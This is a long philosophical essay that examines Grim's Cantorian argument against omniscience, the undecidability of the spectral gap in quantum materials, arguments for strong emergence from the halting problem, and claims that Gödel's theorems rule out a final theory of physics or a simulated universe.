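Grim's argument against a set of all truths does not involve computers, proofs, knowers or languages. It also works for facts. Catterson (2023), in *Truth without truths*, points out that for every set of facts there is the further fact that this set exists, so there are too many facts to form a set. If Grim's argument succeeds, its conclusion is ontological, because it is about which sets exist. But the conclusion depends on how we distinguish one truth from another, and it does not settle whether anything is missing from reality.

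### Does every subset yield a new truth?

Beall (2000), in *A neglected response to the Grim result*, accepts that every subset yields a truth but denies that different subsets yield different truths. He relies on a view, defended by Robert Stalnaker, that a proposition is a function assigning true or false to each possible world, so sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds express the same proposition. A set has the same members in every possible world, so "t₁ belongs to {t₁, t₂}" and "t₁ does not belong to {t₂, t₃}" are both true in all of them and therefore express the same truth.

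Grim had tried to avoid this by joining each truth about membership to a truth that could have been false, such as "snow is white". But "snow is white and t₁ belongs to {t₁, t₂}" is true in the same worlds as "snow is white", so on Stalnaker's view it adds no new truth.

This reply implies that 2 + 2 = 4 and Fermat's Last Theorem are the same truth, which many philosophers refuse to accept. The reply also needs a set of possible worlds. If there is one, each truth corresponds to a set of worlds that includes the actual one, and all these sets form a set. On this account, worlds cannot be sets of propositions, because each notion would depend on the other. Grim also cites an argument by Martin Davies that there are too many possible worlds to form a set, though he describes its premises as messy.

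Catterson objects to counting truths and compares truth to water. A cup of water is water, and so is each half of it, so the concept of water does not determine how many things are in the cup. If propositions also divide into further propositions in many different ways, there is no definite number of truths to compare with the number of subsets. This blocks the argument, but it requires us to give up the ordinary idea that we can tell truths apart and count them.

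### Speaking of all truths without a set

In the correspondence published as *Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments* (Plantinga and Grim 1993), the philosopher Alvin Plantinga is willing to grant that there is no set of all truths, but he does not see why this should matter. We can say that every proposition is either true or not true, and this does not seem to require a set of propositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience* likewise does not mention a set when it defines an omniscient being as one that knows p, for every true proposition p.

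Set theory offers a precedent for making claims about all things of a kind without a collection of them. There is no set of all sets, because all its subsets would be among its members. Yet, as Catterson notes, ZFC proves general claims such as "every set can be well-ordered", meaning that its members can be ordered so that every non-empty subset has a first member.

Grim answered that our only rigorous account of the word "every" uses a set, the domain, which contains the things under discussion. Plantinga replied that this account explains "everything is F" as "every member of the domain is F", and so uses the word it is supposed to explain. If he had to choose, he would rather give up the account than the claim that every proposition is true or not true.

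Grim also gave a version of the argument without sets. Suppose some property belongs to all truths and to nothing else, and call the things that have it t's. Suppose also that we can pair the t's with the properties that apply to some of them, leaving no such property out. Let D be the property of being a t that lacks the property it is paired with. D cannot be paired with any t, for the same reason as before. So there are more such properties than t's, and since there is a truth about each property, there are also more truths than t's.

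Plantinga denies that there is always a property such as D. If we pair every property with itself, D would be the property of not applying to oneself, which would apply to itself exactly if it did not. Since we already know that some conditions do not define properties, he thinks it is more reasonable to reject D than to stop generalizing about all propositions.

Grim replied that even if D is not a property, it is at least a condition, and there is a truth about each condition, so the argument can be restated in terms of conditions. He also objected that Plantinga had no general rule for deciding which conditions define properties. Plantinga said his rule was to give up whichever premise is least plausible, but Grim did not think this was a rule. They agreed that strong intuitions conflict here.

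The problem with Plantinga's position is clearer when the argument is stated in terms of pluralities, meaning several things considered together without a set that contains them. Suppose we can speak of all truths together, and that any condition picks out some of them. The diagonal step shows that not every selection of truths can have a different truth of its own. Grim (2000), in *The Being That Knew Too Much*, finds this unacceptable because it would mean that there are things about which there is no truth at all. This is a serious problem, but it doesn't arise for someone who distinguishes truths as Beall does. For them, every selection has a truth about it, and different selections can share one.

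### Does the argument defeat itself?

Plantinga's most important objection is that Grim cannot state his own conclusion. If we cannot speak of all propositions, then no proposition is about all propositions. But this conclusion is itself about all propositions, so if it were true, it would not exist. An argument for such a general conclusion also needs at least one equally general premise. If the argument were sound, that premise would not exist, so the argument cannot be sound.

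Grim called the objection "a beautiful and deep piece of work" and accepted that there could be no sound argument for the general conclusion. But he thought he didn't need one, because whenever someone claims that a particular proposition is about all propositions, he could use that person's own assumptions to produce a proposition that it leaves out. Plantinga answered that even these arguments need a premise about pairing certain propositions with all propositions, and that such a premise makes sense only if we can speak of all propositions.

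By 2000 Grim had the "gravest second thoughts" about this argument, though he still believed these doubts offered no hope for omniscience. Lembke (2012) considers Plantinga's objection decisive.

The objection is strong against the claim that we cannot speak of all truths. But it does not show which assumption behind the contradiction is false, and Plantinga calls the problem a paradox. It also does not affect the claim that no set contains all truths, because that claim is about sets, and the objection leaves us free to speak of all of them.

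Luna Cabañero (2012), in *Grim's arguments against omniscience and indefinite extensibility*, connects the problem with indefinite extensibility, Dummett's idea that some concepts apply to more things than any precise description of them can cover. If truth is such a concept, "all truths" has no final range. Plantinga's objection applies here too, because the claim that no use of "all" has a final range is itself a claim about all uses of the word.

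### Is reality incomplete?

An incomplete formal system leaves some sentences undecided, but the absence of a set of all truths does not leave any question about the world without an answer. The truths that T omits, such as the truth that t₁ does not belong to {t₂, t₃}, are definite. Grim's argument itself assumes that each truth either belongs to a given subset or does not.

Lampert and Waldrop prove the same result for trivial truths. For every set P, there is the truth that P is identical to itself, and no set contains all truths of this kind. There are too many sets for one set to contain a truth about each of them. Nobody would conclude from this that reality is incomplete about which things are identical to themselves.

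A set of truths could also entail every truth without containing them all. Menzel suggested that a possible world could be a set of propositions that entails, for each proposition, either it or its negation, without necessarily containing either. Truths about which sets have which members could not have been false, so any set of propositions entails them. Plantinga similarly defines a world as a possible state of affairs that includes or excludes every other. Grim replied that both definitions refer to all propositions or all states of affairs, which he thought required a set of them. If Plantinga is right that "every" does not require such a set, this reply fails, and a complete world is possible without a set of all truths.

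To conclude that reality is incomplete, Grim needs the stronger claim that the truths do not form a totality of any kind, even one that we can only speak of in the plural. *Problems with Omniscience* describes his attempt, with Nicholas Rescher, to develop a theory of collections too large to be sets, which they call plena. Each part of a plenum corresponds to a different member of the plenum, which Cantor's theorem forbids for sets. The diagonal step then picks out a part D whose corresponding member d belongs to D if and only if it does not. The theory therefore has to allow that d neither belongs to D nor fails to belong to it, or that it does both.

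In a theory that accepts plena and changes the rules of logic to accommodate them, some questions would lack an ordinary yes-or-no answer, but the original argument does not require anyone to adopt such a theory. Catterson objects that if the truths form a plenum, "God knows every truth" may be neither true nor false even if God exists. Grim does not recommend changing the logic to save omniscience, because he thinks giving up classical logic would do far more damage than giving up the idea of an omniscient being.

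## The undecidable energy gap in quantum materials

Grim's argument concerns truths of every kind and does not involve physics, but physics also has undecidable problems. One concerns the *spectral gap* of a quantum material, the difference in energy between its lowest state and the next one up, which physicists often need to know. Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, proved that no algorithm can tell, for every model of a material on an infinite two-dimensional grid, whether there is a gap.

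A very cold material settles into its lowest-energy state, called the ground state. If there is an energy gap above the ground state, exciting the material takes at least that much energy, and particles that are far apart are almost uncorrelated. Without a gap, arbitrarily small amounts of energy can excite the material, and distant parts of it can be strongly correlated. The gap vanishes at phase transitions, where a material changes from one kind of order to another.

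Several famous problems ask whether a particular model has a gap. In 1983 Duncan Haldane conjectured that certain chains of magnetic particles have one, and this was still unproved as of mid-2026. Another problem concerns Yang–Mills theory, which describes the force between quarks. In November 2026 a committee of physicists reported that OpenAI's proof that the theory exists had passed their tests (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). The related million-dollar prize problem, which also asks for a proof of a gap, was apparently still open a few days later, according to Antipov (2026), in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*.

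### What the theorem states

Cubitt and colleagues considered square grids like those in Shiraishi's example, with d basic states for each particle and fixed rules for neighbours. At most three finite tables of numbers specify each model: one for neighbours in a row, one for neighbours in a column and one for each particle on its own. They asked what happens to the gap as the grid grows without limit.

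A model is *gapped* if it has only one ground state and, on all sufficiently large grids, the gap stays above some fixed positive amount. It is *gapless* if, in the infinite limit, the possible energies form a continuous range that starts at the ground state. Some models are neither, but the proof does not use them. It gives a recipe for a series of models H(1), H(2), H(3), ..., all with the same d. H(n) has a gap of at least 1 if a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, halts on input n, and is gapless if the machine runs forever. An algorithm that could tell the two cases apart would solve the halting problem.

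### How a material can encode a computation

The proof turns a computation, which takes place over time, into a single state that does not change. The idea goes back to the physicist Richard Feynman. If a computation passes through the configurations ψ₀, ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on, quantum mechanics allows a state that combines all of them, each labelled with its time:

(|0⟩|ψ₀⟩ + |1⟩|ψ₁⟩ + ... + |T−1⟩|ψ_(T−1)⟩) / √T

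This *history state* is a complete record of T steps. With suitable interactions, any departure from the rules of the computation raises the energy, so the history state is the ground state. Such interactions are easy to find if they can link any particles, but much harder to find if only neighbours interact and the same rule applies to every pair. Daniel Gottesman and Sandy Irani had already solved this harder problem for a row of particles.

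The interactions must also specify the input n, even though there are infinitely many inputs and the tables have a fixed size. Cubitt and colleagues therefore encoded the binary digits of n in the angle of a complex number in one of the tables. The computation starts with a standard quantum procedure that reads these digits exactly, then runs the universal machine on n.

They next added an energy penalty for the halting configuration, which slightly raises the energy of a halting program's history state. But this configuration is one small part of a history of T steps, and the extra energy shrinks roughly as 1/T². On a single row, the energy difference between halting and running forever disappears as the row gets longer.

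A non-repeating tiling solves this problem. In 1971 Raphael Robinson published a finite set of square tiles with marked edges that can cover the plane, but only in a pattern that never repeats as a whole. The pattern contains outlines of squares whose sizes are the powers of 4, and squares of every size recur throughout the plane. Interactions can enforce this pattern by adding energy for each mismatched pair of neighbouring tiles. Cubitt and colleagues placed a copy of the computation along one edge of every square. Every copy has the same input, but copies on larger squares have more room.

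If the program halts, it halts on every square above a certain size. The number of these squares, and so the total penalty, grows in proportion to the area of the grid. If the program never halts, no square has a penalty. After a fixed correction for squares too small to hold the input, the lowest energy grows without limit if the program halts and stays below 0 if it doesn't. Mismatched tiles could disrupt some of the computations, but the disruption spreads only a limited distance, and each mismatch adds more energy than it saves.

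The last step converts this difference in energy into a gap. Each particle gets one extra basic state, and the system has energy 0 when every particle is in that state. If some particles are in the extra state and others are in ordinary states, the energy is at least 1. The ordinary states combine the computation with a well-known gapless system. If the program halts, the computation raises all the energies of the gapless system far above 0, so the state with energy 0 is the ground state, with a gap of at least 1 above it. If the program runs forever, the gapless system's continuous range of energies begins below 0, so there is no gap. Replacing the gapless system with other systems makes other properties undecidable, such as whether distant particles are strongly correlated.

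The physicist Seth Lloyd claimed in 2016 that he had already proved the result in papers from 1993 and 1994. Cubitt, Pérez-García and Wolf replied in *Comment on "On the uncomputability of the spectral gap"* (2016), distinguishing the question for quantum systems in general from the question for systems of many interacting particles.

### Single models, chains and thermal equilibrium

Although the theorem is about a family of models, Cubitt and colleagues concluded that for any consistent formal system in which one can do mathematics, there are particular models for which the axioms do not determine whether there is a gap. They wrote that their methods could not pinpoint these models, but one can be identified within their own family. If n encodes a program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC, then H(n) is gapless exactly if ZFC is consistent. So if ZFC is 1-consistent, it can neither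 prove nor disprove that H(n) has a gap. Anyone who believes that ZFC is consistent has equally good reason to believe that this model is gapless. Nobody has shown that a question physicists were already asking, such as Haldane's, is independent in this way.

Chains of particles are usually easier to analyse than grids. The tiling method does not work for them, because once a tile appears twice in a row of tiles, whatever came between the two can repeat forever. Bausch, Cubitt and colleagues (2018), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension*, nevertheless proved that the problem is undecidable for chains. The interactions they designed divide the chain into segments, each with its own copy of the computation. Each segment lowers the energy slightly, and shorter segments lower it more, but a segment too short for the program to finish incurs an energy penalty. If the program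 halts, the lowest-energy arrangement has many segments just long enough for it to finish, and their reductions add up without limit as the chain grows. If it never halts, the penalty outweighs the reduction at every segment length. The chain is gapless if the program halts and has a gap of at least 1 if it does not, which is the reverse of the two-dimensional result.

Naoto Shiraishi and Keiji Matsumoto proved a similar result about thermalisation, in which a system left to itself settles into thermal equilibrium. No algorithm can tell, for every chain of this kind, whether it will thermalise. According to *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022), the proof again encodes the halting problem, as do proofs about phase diagrams and how a system's description changes with scale. *What the foundations of quantum computer science teach us about chemistry* (2021) points out that quantum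 computers do not help with such problems.

### Is it the material or the method that is undecidable?

Each model in these families is either gapped or gapless. The undecidability proof depends on this, because it shows that H(n) is gapped if a certain program halts and gapless if it does not. But there is no general method for determining whether a given model is gapped. Some models outside the families are neither gapped nor gapless, but this is because the strict definitions of the two terms do not cover every case.

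A real sample contains finitely many particles, so an algorithm can calculate its energies to any precision. For a visible piece of material, though, the calculation would be far too long to carry out. Whether a model is gapped depends on all sizes at once. In the chain whose program never halts, for example, the gap is at least 1 at every length. We can confirm this for any particular length by calculation, but no algorithm can settle the general claim for every such chain. This resembles the Gödel sentence, whose instances Peano arithmetic can check one by one.

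Physicists use infinite models because large samples normally behave in almost the same way, but this can fail in the undecidable models. If the program halts, a growing grid looks gapless until it reaches a threshold size, when a gap of size 1 suddenly appears. No algorithm can compute this threshold from the description of the model. It may be larger than any sample that could exist, in which case the infinite model is gapped but every actual sample behaves as if it were gapless. The undecidable fact is then about the idealised infinite model, not about any actual material.

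Physicists may need the infinite limit, because they define phases of matter and the transitions between them in terms of it. But defined this way, "gapped" and "gapless" are labels for models, and they apply to real samples only approximately. The samples could still have definite properties even if nobody can compute the right label for some models.

Because the threshold size is uncomputable, no method of extrapolating from small systems to infinite ones can be reliable in general. Xu, Schötz and colleagues (2026), in *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below*, describe an ordinary example, a magnet on the kagome lattice (a pattern of triangles and hexagons). Large simulations first gave strong evidence of a gap, but later ones found signs that there is none. The question is still open, though nobody has shown that it is undecidable in any formal system.

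Xu and colleagues also asked whether the undecidability depends on the edges of the system. Excitations at the ends of a finite chain can close the gap even if there is one everywhere else. They therefore defined a gap for the infinite chain, which has no ends, based on the energy needed to disturb the ground state locally, and proved that this gap is undecidable too.

| System | If the program halts | If it runs forever |
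|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional grid | Gap of at least 1 | No gap |
| Chain with ends | No gap | Gap of at least 1 |
| Infinite chain without ends | No gap | Gap of at least 4 above some ground state |

They did find an algorithm that produces decreasing upper limits on this gap, which converge to the true value. Suppose we know that a chain has either no gap or a gap of at least 1. If there is no gap, the limit eventually falls below 1, and we then know there is none. If there is a gap, the limit never falls below 1, but we can never rule out that it will do so later. For the kagome magnet, the algorithm gives an upper limit of 0.94 times the strength of the interaction between neighbours.

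The undecidable models also require extremely precise interactions. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, added a small energy ε to each boundary between segments in the 2018 chains. This makes the problem decidable for the altered chains, however small ε is. The reward for a segment shrinks so quickly with its length that beyond some length the added energy outweighs it. A program that needs more room than that has the same effect as one that never halts, so checking chains up to a fixed length is enough to decide the problem.

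No real chain has exactly the interactions that the 2018 models require, so the models do not describe any actual material. They still show that no algorithm can decide for every chain whether it has an energy gap. For the two-dimensional models, Castilla-Castellano and Lucia think it is unclear whether a small change would have the same effect, because the tiling is much more rigid. All the constructions use particles with a very large number of basic states, while some simple chains of two-state particles have been solved completely.

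### From the halting problem to emergence

In the undecidable models, the interactions between particles determine whether there is a gap, but no general method can derive the answer from those interactions. Philosophers have a related notion, emergence, for properties of a whole system that in some sense do not reduce to its parts. In Mark Bedau's terminology, a property is weakly emergent if one can predict it from the parts only by simulating every intermediate step. It is strongly emergent if it does not follow from the parts at all. David Chalmers considers consciousness a clear case of strong emergence.

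Murialdo, Céspedes and Cifuentes (2025), in *A Deductive Argument for Strong Emergence Based on The Halting Problem*, argue that it is plausible that strongly emergent phenomena exist. They work within digital physics, the view that the universe is a computer or that a computer could fully model it, and make four assumptions:

- The universe is a deterministic Turing machine or a simulation running on one.
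- It can carry out only a finite number of computational steps in its lifetime.
- After the beginning, only random information can enter it from outside.
- Nothing in it has access to infinite computing power.

In such a universe, some programs halt although nobody could ever work out that they do. If every halting program had a shortcut of at most N steps showing that it halts, we could solve the halting problem by trying every shortcut up to that length. So for any N, including the total number of steps available to the universe, some halting programs have no such shortcut.

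### Checking an answer that nobody could calculate

Murialdo and colleagues then use the theorem MIP* = RE, by Zhengfeng Ji and others, which states that two classes of problems are the same. RE contains the problems for which a program can eventually confirm every "yes" answer, such as whether a given program halts. MIP* contains the problems for which a verifier with limited time can check a "yes" answer by questioning several provers. The provers may lie and cannot communicate with each other, but they share entangled particles, which give correlated results when measured far apart.

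Murialdo and colleagues use a simpler game to explain how questioning can replace calculation. A blind woman has two marbles that feel the same, and a sighted man tells her that they have different colours. She swaps them behind her back a secret number of times, shows them to him and asks which is which. If he were guessing, his chance of being right N times in a row would be 1 in 2^N. After several correct answers in a row, she has good evidence that the colours differ, although she cannot see them.

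For the halting problem, the verifier turns a program into a game of questions for two provers. If the program halts, they have a strategy that wins every time. If it runs forever, they will probably lose whatever they do. The verifier's work does not depend on how long the program takes. Henry Yuen, who helped prove the theorem, explains, "The verifier never actually runs M in this game", where M is the program. A win is evidence that the program halts, but a loss does not establish whether it halts or runs forever.

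### Six criteria for strong emergence

Murialdo and colleagues argue that a question and its answer are strongly emergent if they meet six criteria within a closed system, such as the universe they describe:

1. The system has room for the question and its possible answers.
2. The answer is objectively true, and not random.
3. Nobody can derive the answer from basic facts using the system's own resources.
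4. The system has room for evidence that would support the answer.
5. Learning the answer can have physical effects.
6. People or machines within the system can discover the answer and the evidence for it.

They illustrate the fifth criterion with a robot that acts as the verifier and flaps its wings if the provers win. The robot's behaviour depends on how it was built and on the signals it receives. They think it also depends on the fact that the program halts, which they call "ethereal information". Since nobody in the universe could derive that fact from the bottom up, they conclude that its influence would enter at a higher level.

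They believe that our universe meets the first five criteria, but argue only that the sixth is plausible. Meeting it for the halting problem would require people who simply know which programs halt. They consider the existence of such people unlikely. Their main supporting example is someone who wonders whether they are a Boltzmann brain, a brain that formed by chance in empty space with false memories. This person could check a published solution to a mathematical problem that is hard to solve but easy to check. A correct solution would be evidence of an outside world. But computers in that world could have found it by ordinary calculation, so the example does not show that people could discover what their universe could never compute.

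For any fixed amount of entanglement, a computer can calculate the provers' best chance of winning to any accuracy. If one fixed amount were enough to reliably win the game for every halping program, this calculation would solve the halting problem. So if the universe has a limited amount of entanglement, some halting programs have games that no provers could reliably win.

### If earlier states entail the later ones

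Murialdo and colleagues partly acknowledge a more basic difficulty with their argument. They write that the basic facts probably do logically entail that the program halts, even if nobody can derive it. They also accept that their version of strong emergence may cover only future states that follow logically from earlier states, the laws of nature and random inputs.

Some earlier writers called a phenomenon strongly emergent if even Laplace's demon, an imaginary being with unlimited computing power, could not predict it. The halting program does not meet this definition, because the demon could run it until it halted. Murialdo and colleagues instead ask what nobody could predict with any finite amount of computing power. The program can also be proved to halt, since every halting program can be proved to halt even in Robinson arithmetic. But the proof is too long for anyone in a bounded universe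 to complete, which limits what they can know.

To reach a conclusion about what exists, Murialdo and colleagues need a further premise. They hold that in digital physics, the universe cannot bring about from the bottom up what it cannot derive from the bottom up. This has some appeal if computing a state is the same as producing it. But to make the robot flap its wings, the universe has to produce only the questions, the provers' replies and the robot's check, all of which can have ordinary physical causes. It does not have to run the long program. The fact that the program halts explains why a winning strategy exists without being an additional cause, much as the fact that 23 is prime explains why nobody can arrange 23 marbles in several equal rows of more than one marble.

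Murialdo and colleagues also imagine two universes that differ only in whether the program halts. The provers send the same signals in both, but the robot accepts them in only one, after which the universes develop differently. Yet they grant that two universes with the same physical constitution would have the same answer, which means one of the pair is impossible. They reply that the two are hypothetical versions of a single universe, and that its inhabitants, working from the bottom up, cannot tell them apart. But then the two differ only in what the inhabitants know.

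They accept that meeting all six criteria could count against digital physics rather than in favour of strong emergence. That seems the better conclusion. If people in distant cities kept winning these games for programs that the universe apparently could not run to the end, the simplest explanation would be that the universe had more computing power than we had assumed.

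## Incompleteness, a final theory of physics and the simulation hypothesis

Murialdo and colleagues assumed that a computer could fully model the universe, and asked what the universe's inhabitants could find out. Other writers think the incompleteness theorems rule out such a model. Some also doubt that there can be a final theory of physics, a set of fundamental laws that no deeper laws explain. They usually start by arguing that a final theory would have to include arithmetic, so Gödel's theorems would apply to it.

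### Hawking's change of mind

In 1979 the physicist Stephen Hawking thought that physicists might have a complete theory of the universe by the end of the century. In his lecture *Godel and the End of Physics*, Hawking (2002) explained why he had changed his mind. He called the laws of nature complete if they let us, at least in principle, predict the future as accurately as we like from the state of the universe at one time.

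Hawking saw one obvious connection with Gödel. A physical theory is a mathematical model, so if some mathematical results cannot be proved, the answers to some physical problems cannot be predicted. His example was Goldbach's conjecture, restated with wooden blocks. Can we always divide an even number of blocks into two piles, neither of which can form a rectangle of more than one row? He set the example aside because, for any particular number of blocks, a finite number of trials gives the answer.

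Hawking put more weight on the fact that we and our theories are part of the universe we describe. A physical theory therefore refers to itself, as Gödel's sentence does, and "one might therefore expect it to be either inconsistent or incomplete". Storing a theory also takes particles, which have energy and therefore mass, and too much mass in one region collapses into a black hole. He and Jacob Bekenstein had found that the information in a black hole is proportional to its surface area, not its volume. But every version of M-theory, then his candidate for the final theory, assigned a value to the quantum wave function at each point of space, which would take an infinite density of information. He suspected that even a version without this fault would be incomplete.

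Gödel's proof requires a formula in the theory's own language that represents the theory's proofs. A theory doesn't meet this requirement just by being part of the world it describes. For example, a printed copy of Newton's laws falls to the floor in accordance with those laws, and no paradox follows. The limit on information is a physical constraint, but it would hold even if arithmetic were complete.

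Incompleteness about numbers also leaves no physical law unstated. If a final theory contains arithmetic, Gödel's theorems guarantee that it cannot prove certain claims about whole numbers, such as the coded claim that the theory is consistent. None of these claims describes a missing force or particle. Hawking's own standard requires predictions from a given state to a given time, and if the laws are computable, each such prediction is a calculation that ends. The questions that a computable theory may be unable to answer concern unlimited time or size, such as whether an infinite grid of particles has an energy gap.

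Hawking's suspicion that no finite list of principles describes the universe may still be true, but Gödel's theorem is no evidence for it. Hawking was glad that physicists, like mathematicians, would never run out of work, and according to *Goedel and Physics*, the physicist Freeman Dyson also took incompleteness to mean that science would never end. The theorem does support a weaker version of this hope, that even after someone had written down the last law, there would always be more to learn about what the laws imply.

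### Kiefer's case against the continuum

Claus Kiefer, the physicist whom Wolchover interviewed, notes in *Gödel's Undecidability Theorems and the Search for a Theory of Everything* (2024) that general relativity and string theory treat space-time as a continuum, with as many points as there are real numbers. He argues that anyone who does so has to face the continuum hypothesis (CH), which the standard axioms of set theory leave open. He concludes that we could decide whether a theory is final only if space-time is discrete and a finite number of quantities is enough to describe the state of the world.

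In his 2026 statement to Wolchover, Kiefer said that the continuum hypothesis leads to undecidable questions in quantum field theory, such as whether certain systems of atoms have an energy gap. He said this happens because the calculation places the atoms in a continuum. Since a final theory should have no undecidable statements, he inferred that space and time have only countably many points.

The energy gap is not an example of undecidability arising from the continuum. Cubitt and colleagues proved their theorem for particles on a grid, which has only countably many points, and they derived it from the halting problem. In his 2024 paper Kiefer himself traces the result to the halting problem and to the limit of infinitely many particles. *Undecidability in Spacetime Geometry via the AdS/CFT Correspondence* (2026) gives the same account for chains of particles, then argues that the undecidability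 survives the passage to a continuum. In that case the undecidability still originates in the discrete system.

In any case, CH could not be the cause. Whether one of these models has a gap depends on whether a program halts, which is a question about whole numbers. Gödel's and Cohen's methods change whether CH is true without changing any truth about whole numbers, so adding CH or its negation to ZFC settles none of the gap questions that ZFC leaves open.

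Kiefer's 2026 proposal also fails, because the gap theorem applies to spaces with countably many points. His stricter condition from 2024 works better, because an algorithm can calculate the energies of any finite system. But a theory of a finite world would still leave some sentences undecided if its language included ordinary arithmetic. Discreteness is also an odd way to avoid incompleteness, since Tarski's elementary theory of the real numbers is complete and Gödel's proof depends on the whole numbers.

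The argument also relies on the premise that a final theory must decide every statement. Kiefer quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg's view that a theory would be final if it ended the search for deeper principles. A theory could do that while leaving CH open. CH would matter to physics if the result of some measurement depended on it, but Kiefer names no such measurement. He gives the number of points in space-time as ℵ₁, which is correct only if CH is true, but nothing in his discussion would change if the number were ℵ₂.

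Space-time may still be discrete. Kiefer mentions reasons to think so that do not depend on Gödel, including the infinite results that physicists must remove from quantum field theory calculations. He writes that the final answer "can eventually only come from the empirical".

### An argument that the universe is not a simulation

According to the simulation hypothesis, our universe is a computation running on a computer in some larger reality. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, claim to refute it. They argue as follows:

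1. A theory of quantum gravity, which would unite quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity, is a formal system F. Its language has symbols for quantum states, fields and curvature. Its axioms are physical principles, from which space-time itself emerges.
2. F is consistent and includes arithmetic, so some sentences of its language are true but unprovable in F. By Tarski's theorem F cannot define truth for its own language, and by Chaitin's theorem it cannot decide any sentence above a certain complexity.
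3. Some of these unprovable truths are physical facts, such as which microstate a black hole is in.
4. A complete theory must therefore add to F a truth predicate T and a rule of inference that no algorithm can carry out. They call the enlarged theory the Meta-Theory of Everything.
5. Any simulation is an algorithm, so it could reproduce at most F. The enlarged theory produces the universe, so the universe is "definitely not a simulation".

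A black hole's microstate is the exact arrangement of its smallest constituents, whatever they are. Black holes have entropy, which suggests that an enormous number of microstates look the same from outside.

### Which unprovable sentences are physical facts?

Faizal and colleagues define a true sentence of F as one that holds in the natural numbers. This makes sense for "7 is prime" but not for a sentence about curvature, because the natural numbers contain no curvature. We can translate arithmetic into F's language, and Gödel's theorem then applies, but the unprovable sentences it provides are translations of sentences about numbers. Linking such a sentence to a physical property takes further work. Cubitt and colleagues did this by designing a material whose energy levels depend on whether a program halts.

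The appeal to Chaitin does not help, because his theorem covers only statements that a particular string is complex, not all complex sentences. A black hole's microstate might therefore need an immensely long description and still be derivable in F.

The laws of nature leave initial conditions open, which is a simpler reason why F would not prove which microstate a black hole is in. Kiefer recalls the physicist Eugene Wigner's view that separating the laws from the initial conditions was a remarkable discovery of Newton's age. Newton's laws do not imply where the Moon is tonight unless we add where it was earlier, and nobody regards this as a case of Gödel's theorem. A black hole's microstate likewise depends on what went into it, and the programmer of a simulation could supply that information at the start.

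Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) give a fuller defence in a companion paper written with Behnam Pourhassan, *Can quantum gravity be both consistent and complete?* They distinguish two views. On "universal actualism", everything that follows mathematically from the final theory is physically real, and they take this to include its unprovable truths. On "selective actualism", only some of what follows is real. In that case, either some unprovable truths are real or something must have removed them all, which they argue no algorithm could do.

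Faizal and colleagues' case for universal actualism overlooks Gödel's completeness theorem. They describe F as a first-order system, so it proves everything that follows from its axioms, and so its unprovable sentences are not among its consequences. Someone can therefore believe that all the consequences of the final theory are physically real without believing the same of any Gödel sentence.

Selective actualism does not need anything to remove the unprovable sentences either. Suppose the physical facts are those about what happens at a particular place and time. A computer can recognise sentences about such events from their vocabulary, without knowing which of the sentences F can prove.

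Faizal and colleagues are also more cautious in the companion paper. They grant that only "a vanishingly small fraction" of unprovable statements could plausibly concern physical properties, and that showing this for any of them takes an explicit construction. They say they have not proved that their examples from quantum gravity are undecidable, but they give physical reasons to expect that they are. The identification of Gödel sentences with facts about black holes is therefore a conjecture, although they treat it as established in their argument against simulation.

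### What the truth predicate adds

Faizal and colleagues give four conditions for their truth predicate T. One is that T certifies a sentence only if the sentence holds in every model of F. By the completeness theorem, F already proves every such sentence, so T certifies nothing new. It therefore cannot certify F's Gödel sentences, although the paper claims that it certifies all of them.

Requiring only that the sentence hold in the standard model would easily repair the condition. T would then amount to arithmetical truth, which no computer can list in full. But proving F's Gödel sentence does not require such a strong predicate. If we add Tarski's clauses for truth to Peano arithmetic and extend induction to formulas containing the truth predicate, the resulting theory proves the Gödel sentence of Peano arithmetic, and a computer can check the proof. A predicate that no algorithm can capture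 is necessary only if a single theory has to contain every arithmetical truth.

Faizal and colleagues want a complete theory, but a theory can be complete in two senses. Cui (2026), in *Discussion on Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, calls a theory logically complete if it proves every true sentence of its language, and empirically complete if it explains all observed phenomena. Gödel's theorem implies that F is logically incomplete. The argument against simulation depends on F being empirically incomplete, which does not follow from the theorem.

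Cui recommends giving up the demand for completeness and accepting undecidable truths as a result of the universe's complexity, yet agrees that the universe cannot be a simulation. These positions do not fit together well, because the demand for completeness was the reason for adding T, and T is the only part of the enlarged theory that a computer could not reproduce.

Faizal and colleagues also claim empirical support. They count every undecidable property physicists find, such as whether a system has an energy gap or reaches thermal equilibrium, as evidence that the truth predicate T operates in nature. But the undecidability theorems concern whole families of idealised infinite models, and calculating the energies of a real sample does not require a truth predicate.

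### Proving and running

Even if some unprovable sentences were physical facts, a computer might still be able to simulate the universe. Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, distinguishes two kinds of limit that the argument against simulation conflates. Epistemic incompleteness limits what we can prove within a formal system, while ontological incompleteness limits what can exist or what the system can compute.

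Redden's example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, played on a grid of square cells, each either alive or dead. At every step, a living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Some patterns work as general-purpose computers, so no algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually settle down. But the game is still easy to run, because each generation depends only on the one before it.

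We can even build a pattern that searches for a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that this search never ends, but an ordinary computer can work out any generation of the pattern, given enough time and memory. The simulation doesn't need that proof to be exact, since the search is endless whether the pattern is simulated or runs on a grid of real cells. In the same way, if the laws of our universe are computable, an exact simulation would have the same unprovable truths as the universe itself.

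This is a decisive objection to inferring from unprovable truths that simulation is impossible. Faizal and colleagues could avoid it by claiming that T affects what happens next, so that some physical process has an outcome no algorithm could produce. They suggest this for the collapse of the wave function, where Penrose looked for non-computable physics, and in the companion paper they describe collapse as neither random nor algorithmic. But this is an additional hypothesis about physics that does not follow from Gödel's theorem.

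### Non-computable processes in nature

Redden accepts that the conclusion would follow if some physical process performed hypercomputation, meaning that it solved a problem no Turing machine can solve. He replies that nobody has shown such a process to be physically possible, which he attributes to the Church–Turing thesis.

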